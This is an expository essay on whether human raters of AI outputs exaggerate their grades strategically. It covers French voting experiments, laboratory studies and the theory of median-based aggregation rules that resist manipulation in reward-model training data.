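If the voter knew *x*, the best grade for C would be either 0 or 2. If *x* is 0 or 1, B can't win, so the voter should give C a 2 to keep A from winning. If *x* is 2, B has an even chance against A, so the voter should give C a 0. For a voter who doesn't know *x*, the middle grade provides some protection against A without reducing B's chance too much.

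In a large election, being unsure would not make the middle grade best, because its value would always be exactly the average of the values of the lowest and highest grades. With seven voters, the first point for C does less damage than the second. If *x* is 2, the first point reduces B's chance of winning from a half to a third, and the second reduces it from a third to zero. Averaged over *x*, the first point gains the voter 0.11 and the second loses the voter 0.11. Myerson and Weber's model leaves out three-way ties, which are not rare with seven voters.

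The middle grade is best whenever the voter thinks the chance that *x* is 2 lies between about 27% and 43%, so the example doesn't depend on the odds being exactly equal. Núñez and Laslier also proved that the equilibrium still holds if every voter has a small chance of filling in the wrong ballot. However, the middle grade isn't honest. The voter values C at 1 and B at 6, so an honest grade for C on this scale would be about a third of a point, which rounds to 0. A developer therefore can't assume that raters who use the middle of the scale are grading honestly.

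An earlier version of *Overstating* concludes that voters in small electorates no longer need to exaggerate, but that adding grades doesn't significantly change which candidates can win.

### Three raters who can't see one another's grades

With three raters, strategic middle grades are possible but may be uncommon. Suppose one rater values output A at 10 and output C at 0, grades them 4 and 0, and has to grade output B. The output with the highest total wins. The rater knows nothing about the other two raters and treats each of their grades as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Averaged over all combinations of those grades, the rater's best grade for B is 0 if B is worth less than about 8.5, 4 if it is worth more than about 9.0, and 1, 2 or 3 only between those values.

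The cut-off is much higher than in a large election. In a large election where all close races are equally likely, a rater gives B the top grade as soon as it is worth more than 5. In a panel of three, the rater's 4 for A has already made A the likely winner, so points for B are more likely to stop A from winning than to stop C.

When the grades train a policy, a middle grade can also be best if the rater is unsure how the others will grade and can move the policy a long way. In one example, three raters grade outputs A, B and C from 0 to 4, β is 5, and the starting policy gives each output the same probability. One rater has utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, and again gives A a 4 and C a 0. This rater thinks it equally likely that the other two raters' grades for A, B and C total 4, 4 and 0 or that they total 0, 6 and 7.

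| Grade for B | Expected utility if the others' totals are 4, 4, 0 | Expected utility if they are 0, 6, 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 9.97 | 3.02 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 9.86 | 5.05 | 7.46 |
| 3 | 9.36 | 5.79 | 7.58 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 5.96 | 6.98 |

The best grade is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, as the rule for a known policy requires. For a rater who can't tell which case applies, the best grade is 3, because the first few points are enough to lift B past C in the second case, and only the last one or two hurt A much in the first. That is close to the rater's honest grade of 2.4.

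This depends on strong training. At β = 0.5, each extra point has nearly the same effect, and the top grade is best again, though the five grades differ by only about 0.03 in value. The prediction that raters will give extreme grades is therefore most reliable when each rater has little influence, which is also when they gain least by exaggerating.

### Who grades which outputs

Small panels are common because grades are expensive. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a dataset of ratings for AI-generated images and videos, averaged at least three raters per training example and at least 12 per test example. The paper describes an international recommendation of 15 raters as impractical. Even with fewer raters, the dataset cost about $150,000. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends collecting more responses per item as an efficient way to get statistically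 significant results when evaluating models, but reports that datasets suitable for studying the question are scarce.

Each rater also sees only a few of the outputs the policy could produce. Suppose a rater grades two answers to a prompt, as in HelpSteer2. In an election between those two, a strategic voter would give one a 4 and the other a 0. But the policy might produce thousands of other answers, most of them worse than either. Both answers are then better than the policy's average, so a strategic rater who wants to improve the model gives both a 4. The developer learns that the rater likes both but not which one is better. A rater who has never seen the policy's other answers also has to guess its average, so raters with the same opinions could use different cut-offs.

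A reward model trained on such data depends heavily on who grades which outputs, even when everyone is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using existing judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. In one experiment, 104 people each judged three of 104 responses, and each response received three judgments. The researchers used people's past judgments to predict who would be likely to call which response unsafe, and assigned them accordingly. They kept each person's workload and each panel's gender balance the same, and trained the model on the average of the real judgments.

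The model trained on these assignments flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past judgments. The effect was much smaller on a different split of the same data, where the figure rose from 0% to 5%. Assignments that ignored past judgments also varied by chance, and models trained on different ones disagreed on average on between 0.2% and 13% of decisions across four versions of the experiment.

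Liu and colleagues also used ratings of how dangerous road scenes in videos looked. With three raters per video, deliberate assignment let them raise a model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.5. With six raters, they could raise the scores by 3.9 points or lower them by 2.5, so doubling the number of raters gave little protection.

They studied a developer's employee or contractor who controls the assignments, but raters who choose their own tasks have some of the same power. A rater who dislikes cautious answers could seek them out and grade them honestly, and the reward model would then score other cautious answers low too. Exaggerating would make each grade count for more. A rule that flags extreme grades would catch only the exaggeration. On the road videos, Liu and colleagues fixed some of the assignments in advance, without using anyone's past judgments, and this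 narrowed the gap between the models steered up and down.

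## How often people exaggerate when they grade

Voting theory predicts that strategic voters will use only the ends of a graded scale, but a sceptic may reply that few raters are strategic. Researchers have tested this by observing how people grade, mostly at French polling stations and in economics laboratories, and the results differ greatly between the two settings.

### Graded ballots at French polling stations

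During the first round of the 2017 French presidential election, researchers invited people who had just cast their official vote to vote again under other rules. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, report that 1,677 people took part, a little over half of those who voted at the four polling stations involved. Two of the stations were in Strasbourg and two in Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a graded ballot for the same eleven candidates. The grading scale was chosen at random, and in Hérouville it ran from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5.

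| Hérouville, 2017 | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Only end grades, all eleven candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only end grades, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Full range of the scale used | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The row for the major candidates is the fairest test, because a strategic voter doesn't care what grade a candidate with no chance of winning gets. Even among the major candidates, more than four in five voters gave at least one middle grade.

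Strategic voters have no use for the middle grades, however many there are, so they would have filled in end-only ballots equally often on both scales. But the share of end-only ballots was half as large on the longer scale. Since participants were assigned a scale at random, about half of the people who used only 0 and 3 for the major candidates would probably have used a middle grade if they had been given the longer scale. That leaves roughly 9% of participants who could have been following the theory exactly. Some of those will have been sincere too, since a person who loves one candidate and detests the other four also fills in an end-only ballot. Blank grades counted as 0, so a person in a hurry who marked only a favourite could also produce one.

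A strategic voter loses nothing by giving a favourite the top grade, yet 35% of voters on the longer scale gave nobody a 5. Baujard and colleagues think these voters were keeping the top grade for a candidate who deserved it, even though this reduced their influence on the result.

People also gave middle grades to some candidates more often than to others. On the scale from 0 to 3, 40% of those who did not approve of Emmanuel Macron gave him a 1 or a 2, while only 7% of those who did not approve of Marine Le Pen gave her one of those grades. Both were serious contenders, so strategic voters would have used the ends of the scale for both. The difference makes sense if people were reporting their opinions, because many of Macron's opponents found him acceptable and very few of Le Pen's opponents found her acceptable. Even among those who approved of Macron, 44% gave him a middle grade on the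 shorter scale and 73% did on the longer one.

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment, run in Saint-Étienne, Louvigny and Strasbourg during the 2012 presidential election. Of 4,319 invited voters, 2,340 took part. Those in Strasbourg graded ten candidates from 0 to 20. After the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national result, only 2.94% of all grades were 20s. That is an average of 0.29 per ballot, so at least 70% of these voters gave nobody a 20. Zeros were far more common, at 42%, but that figure again includes blanks. Another 21% of grades were exactly 5, 10 or 15.

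French schools mark from 0 to 20, often with 10 as the pass mark, which probably explains much of this pattern. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads an association that promotes graded voting, has suggested that voters may confuse it with school marking, where teachers have no reason to use only the extreme marks. People who grade AI outputs are marking work, so they should be at least as likely as voters to mark the way teachers do.

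Voters also responded to the labels on the scale, which in theory should make no difference. Adding one point to every grade on a ballot doesn't change the gaps between candidates, so a strategic voter would treat the scale −1, 0, 1 the same as 0, 1, 2. In 2012, the average grade was 0.56 on the 0, 1, 2 scale and the equivalent of 0.82 on the −1, 0, 1 scale. Part of this difference came from counting blanks as 0, which was the lowest grade on the first scale and the middle grade on the second. In 2017, Baujard and colleagues counted blanks as the lowest grade on every scale, and minor candidates still did significantly better in nearly every comparison when the lowest grade was negative. Voters who barely knew a candidate seemed reluctant to give them a −1. A developer who relabels a rating form could shift the grades in the same way, even if no rater has a motive to exaggerate.

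The main weakness of this evidence is that the experimental ballots did not affect who was elected, so participants had nothing to gain from exaggerating. They had also seen no polls taken under these rules. The researchers expect more strategic voting if a country adopted graded ballots, since parties and the press would explain how to use them. But most paid raters are in a similar position to these volunteers, so the French ballots may predict raters' behaviour better than a real election would.

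### Laboratory votes with money at stake

Economists can give people a reason to exaggerate by paying them according to the group's decision. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with 120 people, mainly students, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. The researchers assigned each person an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's decision came to it. In half of the sessions, the decision was the average of the five members' proposals.

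In one set of preferences, a participant wanted to give 5 units to the first project, 10 to the second and 85 to the third. If everyone voted honestly, the averages would be 23, 22.6 and 54.4. By proposing 0, 0 and 100, this participant could move the averages to 22, 20.6 and 57.4 and earn just over one euro cent more. Another participant, whose ideal was 20, 20 and 60, could gain 36 cents with the same proposal because the formula paid much more for small improvements when the result was already close to the participant's ideal.

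Even with stakes this small, only 6.2% of votes under the mean rule were honest, meaning they matched the participant's ideal exactly. About 36% were exactly the votes the researchers had predicted for strategic players, and nearly all of these put the whole budget into one project. Almost half came within 10% of the prediction.

Participants voted honestly less often as they gained experience and information. They first played five rounds without knowing what the others wanted. Honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2.3% in the fifth, excluding the one role in which honesty was the predicted strategy. The same groups then played three rounds knowing everyone's ideal division. In these rounds, honest votes were significantly rarer than in the first five, and the predicted strategic votes were more common.

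People exaggerated less skilfully when the best vote was harder to find. In most cases, a strategic participant only had to put everything into the project they already favoured most. But in one set of preferences, two of the five participants had to back a different project, and only 10.8% of votes in that set matched the prediction. A larger share, 27.8%, were the best reply to the previous round's result, which participants could work out without knowing what anyone else wanted.

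Other experiments suggest that the Karlsruhe figures are at the high end. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had people vote on how much of a public good to provide, and the mean of the votes set the amount. The outcomes fell between what honest voters and fully strategic voters would have produced.

*Utilitarian and Approval Voting* (Laslier, Baujard and colleagues, 2013) describes laboratory elections in France and Canada with groups of 21. Participants' pay depended on how close the winner was to their assigned position. Under plurality voting, participants at the extremes often had to choose between their favourite and a stronger candidate, and they made the strategic choice 80% of the time. In two-round elections, where the reasoning is harder, moderate participants did so only 19% of the time. The researchers conclude that people vote strategically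 when the reasoning is simple and otherwise rely on rules of thumb, such as voting sincerely.

The same experiments included a score ballot with grades of 0, 1 and 2. The centrist candidate won two thirds of the later elections under score voting and all of them under approval voting. If everyone had used only 0 and 2, the two rules should have given much the same results, so some participants were probably still using the middle grade. Groups of 21 may also be too small for the two rules to be equivalent.

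Knowing how others vote seems to affect strategic voting more than knowing their preferences does. In a laboratory test of the Borda rule, manipulation rose significantly when participants learned the others' actual votes as well as their preferences. In an experiment based on De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni's model of proportional elections, experience and learning the previous result also led people to vote strategically.

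Laslier and colleagues report the common objection that researchers in such experiments did all they could to make participants strategic, in particular by paying them. A field experiment comparing rules for combining votes supports this objection. It found no significant difference in behaviour between the rules, and much less strategic voting than in the laboratory.

The laboratory results still show how quickly people learn to exaggerate when they can see that it benefits them. The Karlsruhe participants played in groups of five, knew the rule and saw the result after every round. HelpSteer2's raters worked in similarly small panels, but a rater who never sees the combined grade can't learn from it. A platform that showed its raters running averages and let the same few people grade the same model for months would be much closer to the laboratory conditions.

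### Extreme grades in AI feedback

Data from AI projects is less informative about motives, because developers usually publish grades without knowing what the raters wanted. Most datasets also have too few grades per output to show whether a rater is unusual. Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat dataset is an exception, with 25 raters for each item. Its 31,250 judgments are either grades of single answers or choices between two answers.

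Jiang and colleagues chose requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. AI judges also matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when the answers were similar in overall quality. When a request has many good answers, a cluster of low grades and a cluster of high ones may reflect a difference in taste rather than exaggeration.

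If a dataset shows which grades came from the same person, an analyst can compare each rater with the others who graded the same outputs. Suppose one rater gives the highest or lowest grade to 80% of a set of outputs, and the other 24 raters do so for 30%. The gap can't come from the outputs, but the rater might be strategic, always grade this way, or be rushing.

Raters can also give an output a top mark it doesn't deserve without wanting to promote it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied yes-or-no labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source. One unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that people say yes when most of the sentences are right. A summary with two correct sentences and one false one would then get the top mark instead of the bottom mark.

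Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries. They combined the judgments by taking either the average or the lowest, and checked which came closer to the human label. The average came closer for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

A model that wrongly flags one sentence distorts the lowest score more than it distorts the average, so model errors alone could have produced this result. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences, and the models' error rates were low enough for the test to work. They also looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A person reviewed 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

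In a table of labels, these summaries would look as if generous raters had inflated their grades. More likely, checking every sentence is tiring, so people rely on an overall impression. The yes-or-no form makes the error larger, because a rater who thinks a summary is two-thirds right has to choose one end of the scale.

Public rankings of chatbots are a more obvious target for strategic voting, because developers benefit when their models rank higher. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' choices between pairs of answers. In 2025, Min and colleagues showed in simulations using past votes that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's position there.

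### Telling strategy from other causes

People may give an end grade strategically, out of habit, in haste or because they hold a strong opinion. Counting end grades can't show which reason applies, but changing the grading conditions can, because each kind of grading should respond differently. The predictions below are inferred from the theory and experiments above.

| Cause of end grades | Median replaces mean | Raters see the standings | Raters get more time | Scale gets more middle grades |
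|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Fewer | Grades follow the close race | Little change | Little change |
| Habit | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Haste | Little change | Little change | Fewer | Uncertain |
| Strong opinion | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fewer, if the opinion is not quite extreme |

Raters who want an output's combined grade to match their own opinion have a reason to exaggerate when grades are combined by mean, but not when they are combined by median. Raters who want one output to beat another may still exaggerate under the median, so a test that replaces the mean with the median could miss some strategic raters.

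In the other half of the Karlsruhe sessions, Puppe and Rollmann took the median proposal for each project and rescaled the three medians to add up to 100. Under this rule, 19.0% of votes were honest, compared with 6.2% under the mean. Different people voted under each rule, so chance differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, but it was statistically significant.

The other 81% of votes under the median differed from the voter's ideal, even though exaggeration rarely helped under this rule and none of the participants who could have gained from a clever misreport found it. Many could misreport without hurting their own result, since a single vote often can't move a median, and some said afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others". Honest votes also became rarer over the rounds under both rules. Counting every dishonest vote under the mean as strategic would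 therefore overestimate how much people voted strategically. The rise in the specific votes that theory predicts is better evidence that participants had learned to exaggerate.

Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, tested rules that drop some of the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. Participants exaggerated at every level of trimming except the most extreme, which leaves little more than the median. This suggests that they exaggerated strategically, since people who exaggerate out of habit would have done so under that rule too.

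For AI raters, the cleanest test would have the same people grade comparable outputs under both rules, half starting with the mean and half with the median. If 40% of their grades were at the ends of the scale under the mean and 30% under the median, the difference between the rules would account for ten percentage points. Habit, haste and strong opinions would have to explain the remaining 30%. The researchers would need to explain both rules, since raters can't respond to a rule they don't know about, and tie a bonus or some visible result to the combined grade.

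Showing raters the standings gives a sharper test of strategic exaggeration, because theory predicts which way each grade will move. A strategic rater who values outputs A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 will give B the lowest grade if A and B are nearly tied for first place, and the highest grade if B and C are. Habit or a strong opinion about B can't explain a grade that moves from one end of the scale to the other when the standings change. Researchers could run this test without deceiving anyone by picking prompts on which the real totals happened to be close.

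The same method separates strategy from conformity. Suppose raters who think an answer deserves a 3 learn that its average so far is 6. Those who want to pull the average down will write 0, those who want to fit in will write something like 4 or 5, and the rest will still write 3. Researchers could measure the change by collecting one grade before revealing the average and another afterwards. They would also need a group that grades twice without seeing any average, because people sometimes change their minds on a second reading.

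HelpSteer2 and Infinity-Chat were built for training and testing models. Neither includes a comparison of this kind, so their grades can't show how many raters exaggerate to influence the result.

An experiment that can detect common exaggeration may still miss rare exaggeration. If each rater gives one grade and different people use each rule, researchers need about 350 raters per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of end grades from 40% to 30%. To detect a fall from 32% to 30%, they need about 8,400 per rule. Collecting many grades from each rater would reduce these numbers. But two exaggerators among 100 raters would barely change the average, even though they can be enough to reverse a close result. To find them, researchers would have to look at how each person's grades change with the standings.

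## Medians and other rules for combining the grades of one output

A developer who can't tell which raters exaggerate could combine grades using a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. The obvious candidate is the median, the middle grade when the grades are sorted.

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a response deserves a 3 but gives it a 0 to offset two grades of 6. If the grades are combined by taking the median, the rater gains no advantage by doing this.

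Under the mean rule, the two raters who want a 6 may also adjust their grades. If they expect the 0, each can give a 9, which brings the average to 6. The first rater wants a lower result but has no lower grade to give. Nobody can now gain by changing their grade, and the average equals the median of the honest grades.

### What an average becomes when everyone exaggerates

The match is partly luck, but it also reflects a general result. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) studies a game in which each person names a number on a fixed scale and the result is the average. Each person has an ideal result and likes the outcome less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction.

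Anyone whose ideal is above the average will keep raising their grade until it reaches the top of the scale, and anyone whose ideal is below the average will keep lowering theirs to the bottom. In equilibrium, only people whose ideal equals the average can give a grade in between. Their individual grades can differ from one equilibrium to another (8 and 10 would have worked as well as 9 and 9), but the average is always the same.

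Suppose the five HelpSteer2-style grades from the beginning, 4, 4, 1, 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, are the raters' ideals. We can find the result of strategic grading by starting everyone at 0 and moving raters to 4 one at a time, beginning with the highest ideal. Each move raises the average by 0.8. After three moves it is 2.4, and the next rater wants only a 2, so the process stops. The raters write 4, 4, 0, 4 and 0, which average 2.4. Honest grades would have averaged 2.8.

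Renault and Trannoy showed that this result is always a median, though usually of a longer list. With n raters of equal weight, the list contains their n ideals and n − 1 fixed points that divide the scale into n equal parts. For five raters on a scale from 0 to 4, the fixed points are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, and the full list is

0.8, 1, 1.6, 2, **2.4**, 3, 3.2, 4, 4.

In Conitzer and colleagues' example, the list is 3, 3.33, 6, 6, 6.67, and the middle number is 6. The fixed points pull the result towards the middle of the scale, so it lies between the plain median and the midpoint, or equals one of them. Colluding doesn't help either, because no group of raters can agree on different grades that would give every member a better result.

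A French training tax offers a rough check on the prediction. Firms had to pay the tax but could choose which schools or programmes received it and could split the payment, so each school's share of the money was an average of the firms' choices. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) reports that firms, especially small ones, typically gave the full amount to one institution. This fits the prediction, but small firms may also have just wanted to avoid paperwork.

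When a large group votes strategically, the average grade, as a fraction of the scale, equals the share of raters who want a higher result. Renault and Trannoy use this to calculate how far strategy can move the average. If the honest mean is 5 out of 10, the strategic average must lie between about 2.9 and 7.1, while the median of the same opinions could be almost anywhere from 0 to 10. The average does worse near the ends of the scale. Suppose 32% of raters think an output deserves a 3.2 and the rest think it deserves a 0. The honest mean is about 1. If the 32% give it a 10 instead, the average rises to 3.2, and the others can't lower it because they are already giving 0.

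Exaggerated grades therefore do bounded damage to an average if every rater exaggerates. The problem arises when only some do, because the honest raters then have less influence than they would if everyone exaggerated or no one did.

### Moulin's theorem

A developer can remove that difference by asking for honest grades, adding the fixed points to the list, and taking the median. The result is the number that strategic raters would have reached under the mean rule. Under this procedure, no rater gains by submitting a grade other than their ideal.

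Suppose the result is above a rater's ideal. Lowering their grade further changes nothing, because it is already below the middle of the list. They can move the result only by giving a grade above it, which pushes the result further from their ideal. The same argument works in reverse for a rater whose ideal is above the result.

This argument holds wherever the fixed points are. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that varying them gives every strategyproof rule that treats raters alike, depends only on their ideal grades, and never picks a result when another would suit some raters better and none worse. Each such rule is the median of the n raters' grades and n − 1 fixed grades that the designer chooses in advance. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends and simplifies Moulin's result.

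With five raters, a designer chooses four fixed grades, and the result is the median of all nine. Two fixed grades at each end of the scale cancel out and leave the plain median of the raters' grades. Putting all four at the bottom makes the result the lowest of the raters' grades, so any one rater can give an output a low result, which might suit a safety check. Putting all four at the top makes it the highest of the raters' grades.

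Jennings and colleagues single out the evenly spaced version, which they call the uniform median. It is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional, meaning that if raters use only the two ends of the scale, the result's position on the scale equals the share of raters who chose the top. The plain median is far from proportional. If 51 of 101 raters give an output 10 and the other 50 give it 0, the median is 10, but it falls to 0 if one of the 51 switches to 0. The same switch moves the uniform median from 5.05 to 4.95.

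Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, the main advocates of medians, exclude the uniform median. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), they require the combined grade to rise whenever every judge's grade rises. A rule with fixed points can violate this requirement. For example, the uniform median is 3.33 for opinions of 1, 2 and 9 out of 10, and it is still 3.33 for opinions of 1.5, 2.5 and 9.5. The only strategyproof rules that meet the requirement are those that pick the grade in a particular position, such as the middle or the second highest. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* drops the requirement because the rules it excludes can cope better with polarized voters. Dropping it seems worthwhile for AI feedback, as long as the panel is large enough for polarization to show.

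The most important condition in Moulin's theorem is that raters have what economists call single-peaked preferences: each rater has one ideal result and, on either side of it, prefers results nearer to it. A rater may still mind a grade that is too high more than one that is too low. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, found that if raters mind both errors equally, a few more rules become strategyproof, all of them variations on Moulin's medians with jumps.

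A similar result exists for several outputs at once. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes a game in which each voter scores every alternative from 0 to 1, and each alternative gets a share of a budget in proportion to its total score. Voters want the division to be as close as possible to their own ideal. The game has only one equilibrium outcome, and a truthful rule produces the same division directly from the voters' ideals. A trained policy also divides probability among outputs, but its shares depend on the exponential of the scores, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

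### What the median protects and what it ignores

Suppose 90 raters give output A a 6 and output B a 5, and ten others think A deserves a 4 and B a 6. The honest means are 5.8 for A and 5.1 for B. If the ten instead give A a 0 and B a 10, the means become 5.4 and 5.5, and B wins. The medians stay at 6 and 5, and reversing their order would take half of the raters.

The median protects A by ignoring how far the ten raters' grades are from everyone else's. It ignores that distance even when the grades are sincere. Suppose 51 raters sincerely give A a 6 and B a 5, while 49 sincerely give A a 0 and B a 10. The median again picks A, by 6 to 5, although B's mean is 7.45 and A's is 3.06. If the 49 have spotted a dangerous error in A, the developer has discarded the most important information in the data. The uniform median also picks A, but by only 5.1 to 5.0.

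A developer who sees only the grades can't distinguish the 49 from a bloc of exaggerators. The choice between mean and median therefore depends on whether the developer thinks a large minority with strong, sincere objections is more likely than a small minority that is exaggerating. Ordinary paid raters have little reason to exaggerate, so with them the sincere minority seems more likely.

Choosing the output with the highest median can go against the preference of almost every voter. Laslier's *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (2018) gives an example with 101 voters and grades out of 20.

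| | 50 voters | 50 voters | 1 voter | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 14.4 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

B has the better median, but 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. Laslier argues that comparing medians amounts to finding the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy and neglecting the other half.

When outputs are compared by their median grades, adding raters who prefer one output can also make the other win. Laslier describes nine friends who choose restaurant A over B by comparing medians. Two more friends arrive and rate A above B, and the choice switches to B. The same could happen in a pipeline like HelpSteer2's, which adds two raters when the first three disagree widely. Suppose the first three raters give output A grades of 2, 2 and 2 and output B grades of 0, 1 and 3, so A's median is 2 and B's is 1. Two more raters each give A a 4 and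 B a 3. A's median is still 2, but B's rises to 3, so B wins. A has the higher mean both before and after the new grades.

When raters are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, the median of three grades is less precise than the mean, with a variance about 35% larger. Medians also tie more often. If three raters pick grades from 0 to 4 at random for each of two outputs, the two medians are equal 23% of the time, compared with 11% for the two means.

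To learn the median of separate grades, a reward model only has to minimize absolute error instead of squared error. But Moulin's theorem covers one grade at a time, not a model in which each grade also affects the predictions for similar outputs. Some researchers have proposed taking medians of learned reward parameters instead.

### The result a rater wants

Moulin's theorem implies that a rater will report the combined grade they want, which may differ from the grade they think the output deserves. For example, a rater might think A deserves a 6 but want its combined grade to be 10 so that it beats a rival. Under the median, this rater has no reason to report anything but 10.

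Under the median, as under the mean, a strategic rater who wants to change a trained policy gives the top grade to outputs better than the policy's average and the bottom grade to the rest. When raters do this, the plain median can lose more information than the mean, which is the opposite of what a developer would have adopted it for. The literature on medians doesn't discuss this problem. Suppose 55% of raters consider one output better than average, 70% another and 95% a third. On a scale from 0 to 10, their grades have means of 5.5, 7 and 9.5, which still put the outputs in a sensible order, but all three medians are 10. The uniform median would give the same numbers as the mean.

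### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki developed majority judgment, an election rule based on the median. Voters grade each candidate in words, such as Excellent, Good or Poor, and the candidate with the highest median wins. If there are two middle grades, the lower one counts. To break a tie, the rule removes one copy of the shared median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians, repeating until one candidate is ahead.

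If A's grades are 4, 3 and 1 and B's are 3, 3 and 2, both medians are 3. The tie-break removes one 3 from each, leaving 4 and 1 for A and 3 and 2 for B. The lower middle grade is now 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. The two outputs have equal means, and the tie-break in this case favours the one on which raters agreed more.

Gibbard's theorem applies to majority judgment, as it does to every rule for choosing among three or more candidates, and a voter who cares about the winner can manipulate majority judgment even with two. For example, five raters grade candidates A and B on a scale from 0 to 4. Four of them have given A the grades 1, 2, 2 and 3, and B the grades 1, 1, 4 and 4. The fifth thinks A deserves a 4 and B a 3.

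| | Median of A | Median of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest grades (A 4, B 3) | 2 | 3 | B |
| B marked down (A 4, B 0) | 2 | 1 | A |

Balinski and Laraki acknowledge this, and proved that no grading rule within their framework prevents such manipulation when judges care about the order of the candidates. The median offers partial protection. A rater who prefers A while B is ahead can lower B's median or raise A's, but never both. They can lower B's median only if their honest grade for B is at or above it. Their honest grade for A is higher still, and A's median is below B's, so raising their grade for A has no effect on A's median. Under the mean rule, the same rater can usually lower B's result and raise A's at the same time.

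### How much resistance the median adds

Balinski and Laraki also count how many opportunities a rule gives judges, in the worst case, to raise or lower a final grade. Under the mean, each of five judges can do both, which makes ten opportunities. Under the median, the two judges below it can only raise it, the two above it can only lower it, and the judge in the middle can do both, which makes six. No rule in their framework has fewer. In their book *Majority Judgment*, they go further and say the method "resists strategic manipulation, elicits honesty".

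The count gives little indication of whether anyone would want to use these opportunities. Laslier accepts that a median is an excellent way to summarize one set of grades when each person wants the summary to be right. But he argues that in a close contest between candidates A and B, a voter who wants A to win will put A above the contested grade and B below it, as they would under score voting. He also cites work by François Durand that found both rules highly open to manipulation.

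In *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, Darlington (2018) constructs elections that one candidate would win by ten percentage points if everyone voted sincerely. Strategic voting by 1% of voters is enough to reverse the result under score voting, and 1.4% is enough under majority judgment. Darlington invented these elections and prefers a different system, but the examples show that the median's advantage can be very small.

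The median's advantage over the mean was very large in the example with 90 and ten raters, but a short calculation suggests why it doesn't always hold. When 90 raters all give B a 5, moving a few grades from one side of the median to the other leaves it at 5. Suppose instead that a large group's grades for B are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the mean and the median are both 5. If 2% of the raters, who honestly think B deserves a 6, write 0 instead, the mean falls to 4.88 and the median falls to 4.8. The median moves further because few grades lie near the middle. It is therefore a good defence when honest raters mostly agree but a weak one when they don't, and the outputs that divide raters are also the ones somebody is most likely to want to push up or down.

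Practical tests haven't settled the dispute. At a wine competition in the Bordeaux region in 2006, 60 judges in juries of up to five tried majority judgment on 1,247 wines, using five grades from Excellent to Mediocre. According to a preliminary evaluation that Balinski and Laraki quote, the method distinguished the wines correctly, but 97% of the grades fell in three of the five levels. The judges were clearly not exaggerating much, but they were experts assessing wine and may have had no reason to exaggerate under any rule.

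Older political experience is less encouraging. Several American states and cities adopted versions of Bucklin voting between 1910 and 1930. Officials counted voters' first choices, then added second choices, and so on until a candidate had a majority. This is close to finding the candidate with the best median rank. Many voters named only one candidate, and Laslier says it is unclear whether they did so strategically or out of habit. As far as he knows, every place that tried the system gave it up.

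### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest. Sports juries have long used such rules to limit the effect of biased judges. A developer can choose how much protection the rule gives by changing how many grades it drops. Dropping none gives the mean, and dropping as many as possible gives the median.

In the two examples with 100 raters, dropping the ten highest and ten lowest grades for each output works well both times.

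| | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters exaggerate for B | A 5.4, B 5.5 | A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 5 |
| 49 raters sincerely prefer B by a wide margin | A 3.06, B 7.45 | A 6, B 5 | A 3.08, B 7.44 |

The trimmed mean protects against a small group of exaggerating raters but not a large one. If more than ten raters exaggerate, some of their grades remain after trimming, and 18 such raters are enough to make B win. Trimming also discards the grades of small honest minorities, such as ten experts who notice an error that the other 90 raters missed.

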